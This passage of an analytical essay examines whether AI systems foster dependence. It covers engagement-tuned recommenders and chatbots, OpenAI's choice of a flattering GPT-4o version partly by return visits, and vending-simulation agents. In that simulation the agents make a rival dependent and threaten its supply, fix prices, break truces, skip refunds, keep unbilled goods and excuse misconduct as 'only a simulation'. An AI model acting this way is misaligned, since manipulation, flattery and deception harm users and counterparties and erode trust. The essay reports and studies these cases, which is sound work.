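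With a discount factor of 0.95 per visit, each visit counts for 5% less than the one before. A lasting gain of g per visit is therefore worth 20g if it starts at once, but only 7.2g if it starts after 20 visits. Someone who opens the app several times a day makes 20 visits in less than a week, so the system's planning horizon is days or weeks rather than years.

In a simulation based on records of real users, counting later visits helped a little. A simple version of the system brought users back after an average of 2.00 days when it counted only the next return, and 1.96 days when it used a discount factor of 0.9. A live test compared the full system with a standard way of tuning the weights. After about 100 days, the full system's users were opening the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Cai and colleagues consider such gains large for an app of this size.

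So at least one widely used system has pursued the kind of delayed rewards that critics say training doesn't provide. But it can adjust only eight numbers, so it has little scope for strategy, and people may come back sooner simply because they like the videos. A reward for return visits is the same whether users return because the service is good or because they can no longer do without it.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and characters, tried something similar with a language model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how a separate scoring model was trained on records of past conversations to predict, for instance, whether a user would continue after a given reply. The chatbot drafted several replies, typically four, and sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot's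 weights stayed the same. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who returned rose by more than 30%, compared with the same chatbot without scoring.

The scoring model learned only from signals within the conversation, yet more people came back on later days. This supports the idea that a system with a short horizon can have effects that last well beyond that horizon. Chai also selected scoring models over a longer period. When a new one beat the previous best on conversation length, the company gave it to at least 10,000 new users and tracked their visits for 30 days. Chai reported these results itself, and they don't show that anyone became dependent, since users could still chat elsewhere. De Freitas and colleagues later found five apps using emotional appeals when users said goodbye, and Chai's was the least manipulative of them.

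OpenAI used return visits to help choose between versions of a model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure. Engineers narrowed many candidate versions of GPT-4o down to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, then tested these on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered users too much. OpenAI released it anyway, and this was the update it soon withdrew.

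In this case, training on approval produced the flattery, and OpenAI selected the flattering version, HH, partly based on return visits. Nobody has shown that a short trial made HH's users dependent, and OpenAI could reasonably take their return as a sign that they liked the product. Its spokesperson said that the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to".

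Averages can also hide changes in a minority of users. Suppose a new version of a chatbot leaves 98% of users' habits unchanged, but the other 2% return every day instead of every second day. The average daily return rate rises by one percentage point. A provider comparing versions might see a clear improvement, although the entire gain came from people who now rely on the chatbot much more.

OpenAI still wanted users to keep coming back after the failed update. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. In October, ChatGPT's head told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company goal like this can influence which versions of a model the company keeps, even though it isn't itself a reward for the model.

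### Memory and learning from use

An agent with distant goals also needs a way to pursue them over time. A chatbot that forgets everything between conversations can't follow up on last month's effort to make a user more reliant on it. Persistent memory removes that obstacle, but it doesn't by itself give the agent longer-term goals. An assistant can remember a user's entire history and still aim only to please them in the current conversation.

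Memory can still make short-term aims more harmful. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's new memory feature strengthened the flattery in the April 2025 update. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot could tell from descriptions of the users which ones it could manipulate. A chatbot could get the same information about real people by remembering earlier conversations.

Learning from live use connects one conversation with the next more directly. If a developer keeps training a model on its users' ratings, a user who came to rely on the model last month helps to train it this month. Irvine and colleagues planned such a loop for Chai, training the chatbot and the scoring model in turn on the latest conversations. Each round of training could still optimize only the next reply. But if reliant users talk more and give higher ratings, they supply more of the data, and the model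 gradually adapts to them.

Krueger and colleagues tried to break such loops by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner received any benefit from its earlier behaviour. In the simple game, this brought cooperation down to nearly the level without selection, though it still reached 20% in some small populations. It didn't work well in the simulated news service. A provider could try this by regularly moving customers between versions, so that no version gets the credit for customers it has trapped. That would be harder for an assistant with a private memory of each project, because the memory would have to move with the customer.

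## Have AI systems been seen doing it, and did it pay?

Nobody has shown that any of the systems described so far set out to make someone dependent. The clearest known case of an AI agent doing so comes from a simulation in which an agent running a vending machine business made a competitor dependent on it.

### A competitor turned into a customer

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has AI agents run a simulated vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI, the agent in the standard version, Vending-Bench 2, orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees, and is scored on the money it has at the end. Some suppliers are hostile, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. Futurism adds that trusted suppliers can go out of business, so an agent always needs an alternative.

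In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they do so under pseudonyms. They are instructed to maximise their profits relative to the others', because after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and the rest face shutdown.

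Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, quotes these instructions. It also describes a test in which Andon Labs had an earlier version of the model compete against Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Mythos version turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier hadn't billed. Neither of the other models did anything like this.

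Opus 4.6 had exploited competitors' needs before, but unlike the Mythos version, it hadn't created those needs. According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, it noticed in one simulation that a competitor called Owen was short of stock, and sold him KitKats at $1.75, a markup of 75%.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) explains that controlling a competitor's prices is valuable in the Arena because customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose an agent buys drinks at $1.50, sells them to its competitor at $1.75 and charges $2.15 at its own machine. It earns 25 cents on each bottle the competitor sells and 65 cents on each bottle it sells directly. If it can force the competitor to charge $2.20, nearly all the customers come to its machine, and it earns 40 cents more on each bottle the competitor would have sold. But a competitor that sells nothing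 soon stops ordering, and the agent can then no longer threaten to cut off its supply.

The threat is also weaker if the competitor has good alternative suppliers. If it could get the goods from an ordinary supplier in three days, the cut-off would cost it three days of sales, and it would reject any price that cost it more than that. Anthropic doesn't report whether the competitor gave in.

Andon Labs never tested the final version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic would expect it to behave at least modestly better, since it did better in other internal tests. But those tests generally don't combine long runs with several agents, and Anthropic says it has done only limited testing of long-running competition between agents.

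### What later models did

In a May 2026 post, Andon Labs reported no deception or power-seeking of this kind by Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. The post also lists supply leverage among the things Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had done. Anthropic attributes supply leverage to only one of the three models in the earlier contest, so the list probably describes what the models did as a group.

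Opus 4.8's restraint may have had little to do with concern for others. Andon Labs found that when the model declined to do something unethical, it seemed to be trying to avoid the consequences. The agents have a tool for reporting one another's unfair behaviour, and Opus 4.8 considered in its reasoning whether anyone would report it for collusion.

The behaviour partly returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one instance in which the model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and dictate his prices. In its reasoning, the model saw a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This agent stated its aim, whereas missing project notes could result from haste, selection or design. The example doesn't show that the competitor ever became dependent.

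In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was also the only agent that proposed price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

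Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect and gives less weight to how much harm they do. If so, this supports the premise that agents prefer dependence because it attracts less notice. But insurance fraud is a well-known crime, and the model may have learned more firmly that it is wrong.

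In July, Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 began selling wholesale without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is a weaker case of cultivating dependence. A competitor that refused could keep buying from its usual suppliers and was no worse off, so Opus 5 was in effect paying for control over prices. The offer would create dependence only if a competitor accepted it and then either dropped its other suppliers or came to need the discount to stay in business.

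None of this is the quiet, lawful conduct that the argument for dependence relies on. Competitors who agree on retail prices break US and EU competition law even if they are small, and a threat to cut off supply is obvious to whoever receives it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later moved towards similar schemes.

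### Who made the most money

News reports differ on who won the July contest. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic gives the same figure for Opus 5 but reports that Sol won.

The two reports may be mixing up Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena. In Vending-Bench 2, each model runs its business without competing agents. If the $11,182 is Opus 5's score in that test, Opus 5 could have set a record there and still lost the Arena to Sol. Neither report gives a balance for Sol or Kimi K3, so the size of Sol's lead is unknown. The table compares the July contest with the earlier ones.

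| Reported in 2026 | Agent | Conduct towards competitors | Result in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Made a competitor dependent and threatened to cut its supply | Anthropic gives no balances |
| May | Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| June | Fable 5 | Planned to make a competitor dependent, proposed price-fixing | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
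| July | Opus 5 | Tied wholesale discounts to retail prices, broke 11 truces | Lost to Sol, according to TechRepublic |

Fable 5 and Opus 5 both tried to gain control through a competitor's supplies, and both lost to a less aggressive agent. GPT-5.5 turned down every offer to collude and still beat Fable 5. Sol broke two truces, while Opus 5 broke eleven. According to TechRepublic, Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six Arena runs, and Opus 5 paid $8.54. Opus 5 saved a little over $100 per run this way but still lost to Sol.

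Sol wasn't honest either. In a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quotes, the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If customers always chose the cheapest machine, Sol would then have the whole market at a margin of 64 cents instead of a third of it at 65 cents, which would almost triple its profit until the others reacted. An agent that wants to make a competitor dependent has to supply it reliably first, so in this setting breaking a promise brings profit sooner and at a lower cost.

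We can't tell from these rankings how much supply leverage earned, because the models also differ in how well they run a business. Opus 4.8 lost in May partly because it sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine mostly empty. So its loss is poor evidence that milder conduct costs money. Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2, where it had no competing agent to lock in, so its defeat in the Arena may have had nothing to do with its tactics. A proper test would run the same model many times, with and without a rule against supply threats, and compare the balances.

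These agents would probably have earned more by managing their businesses better than by gaining any power over their competitors. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2, more than five times the $11,182 reported for Opus 5.

### A contest that rewards harming others

The Arena's instructions could explain most of this behaviour. They tell each agent to maximise its profits relative to the others', so reducing a competitor's profit by a dollar is worth as much as earning a dollar.

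The bargaining example with the Nash split, where A started with 35 and B with 65, shows how much this changes. The table adds A's position relative to B, which is what an Arena agent would care about.

| What A does | A gets | B gets | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 65 | −30 |
| Weakens B's alternative by 20 | 45 | 55 | −10 |
| Raises the value of the joint work by 20 | 45 | 75 | −30 |

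An agent that cares only about its own share is indifferent between sabotage and better service. An agent in a contest gains 20 from sabotage but nothing from better service, because better service helps its partner just as much, so earning dependence that way is useless to it. A coding assistant's provider, by contrast, loses nothing when a customer prospers. Short planning horizons aren't an obstacle in the contest either, because the agents' objective covers the whole simulated year.

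The simulation mostly lacks the penalties that might deter a real business. A real wholesaler that threatened a customer might lose others or be sued. The agents could complain to management by email, but TechRepublic reports that they always received the same automated reply and nobody intervened. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

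Many of the agents also realised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were simulated, and Andon Labs notes that the model often justified misconduct this way. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson objects that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from real use. An agent that behaves badly only when it thinks nobody real will suffer is still dangerous if it is sometimes wrong.

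The reports of supply leverage describe single incidents and give no rates, whereas cartels and broken truces were counted. Supply leverage could have happened in one run out of five or one out of a hundred. A model that writes thousands of emails in a simulated year will try many tactics, and the testers naturally report the most striking ones.

Most importantly, the victims were competitors. A model might be ruthless towards rivals in a game and still treat the people it works for well, and Anthropic's audits give some support to this. One AI model plays users and sets up situations, and another scores how the tested model responds. One score measures whether the model supports users in acting and deciding for themselves. Anthropic found that the final version of Mythos Preview improved significantly on this score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share weights,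 reports a small decline from that level.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on these audits, yet Opus 5 broke the most truces of any agent in the Arena. Both can be true because the audits mainly test how a model treats its users and whether it helps them do harm. They are a poor test of dependence that takes months to build. An assistant could score well on supporting users' decisions in every session and still never write down how the payment module works.

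A dependent competitor also would not protect an agent from replacement, because the rule for who continues depends only on profit and the competitor has no say in it. At best, the Mythos version could use the competitor's dependence to make money and survive that way. An assistant is in a similar position if a programmer depends on it but only her manager can decide whether to keep it. Her dependence helps the assistant survive only if her work or her complaints affect the manager's decision.

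### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o's users had more influence over its future. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5, and many users protested online. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others wrote that they had lost a friend or partner. About a day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying subscribers. He said the company would consider how much people used its older models when deciding how long to keep them.

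These users were dependent in Emerson's sense, because they valued something about GPT-4o, often its warmth, that they did not find in GPT-5. Their dependence was specific to GPT-4o, since an equally capable model from the same company was no substitute. But there is no evidence that GPT-4o planned this. OpenAI had trained the model on users' approval and compared versions partly by how often people came back, which is enough to explain why some users became so attached.

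The users succeeded because OpenAI depended on them. One subscriber cancelling makes no difference to the company, but thousands complaining in public at once do. Emerson expected weaker parties to join forces like this to reduce the stronger party's advantage. GPT-4o's users did so to keep the model they depended on, which benefited without doing anything.

This matches the earlier calculation of how far an operator will go before it replaces an agent. Suppose keeping an old model available costs the provider 5 a month, and removing it would cost 8 a month in cancelled subscriptions and bad publicity. The provider keeps the model. If most of the attached users later like a newer one, removal might cost only 2 a month, and the provider retires the old model.

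Something like this happened within six months. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that feedback from users who had wanted it back had shaped the personality of its newer models. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

The 0.1% probably understates how many people were attached to GPT-4o, because only paying subscribers could select it and they had to choose it over a newer default. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have been several hundred thousand people. Many of them may have been as dependent in February as in August, but they had less power because they were a smaller group relative to the customers OpenAI could expect to keep.

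GPT-4o's case is therefore evidence that dependence can delay a model's replacement, even when the model has done nothing to cause the delay. The protection was temporary, and OpenAI could weaken it. The company gave its newer models some of the qualities people had missed, which made them better alternatives, and kept GPT-4o available alongside its replacement for months, which gave users time to adjust. An agent that wanted to stay in service permanently would have had to prevent both of these steps.

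The delay also gave GPT-4o no control over anything. Its users asked OpenAI to keep it available, but OpenAI still decided what the model could do and who could use it. A model with plans of its own might have used the extra six months, for instance, to encourage users to campaign for it, but that would have been much easier to notice than people's affection for a chatbot.

A company that depends on a coding assistant could keep it without protesting, by renewing the contract, as long as the choice of assistant is the company's own. But if the provider decided to retire the model, the company would be in the same position as GPT-4o's users, and a firm with one programmer and an undocumented payment module would attract much less attention than they did.
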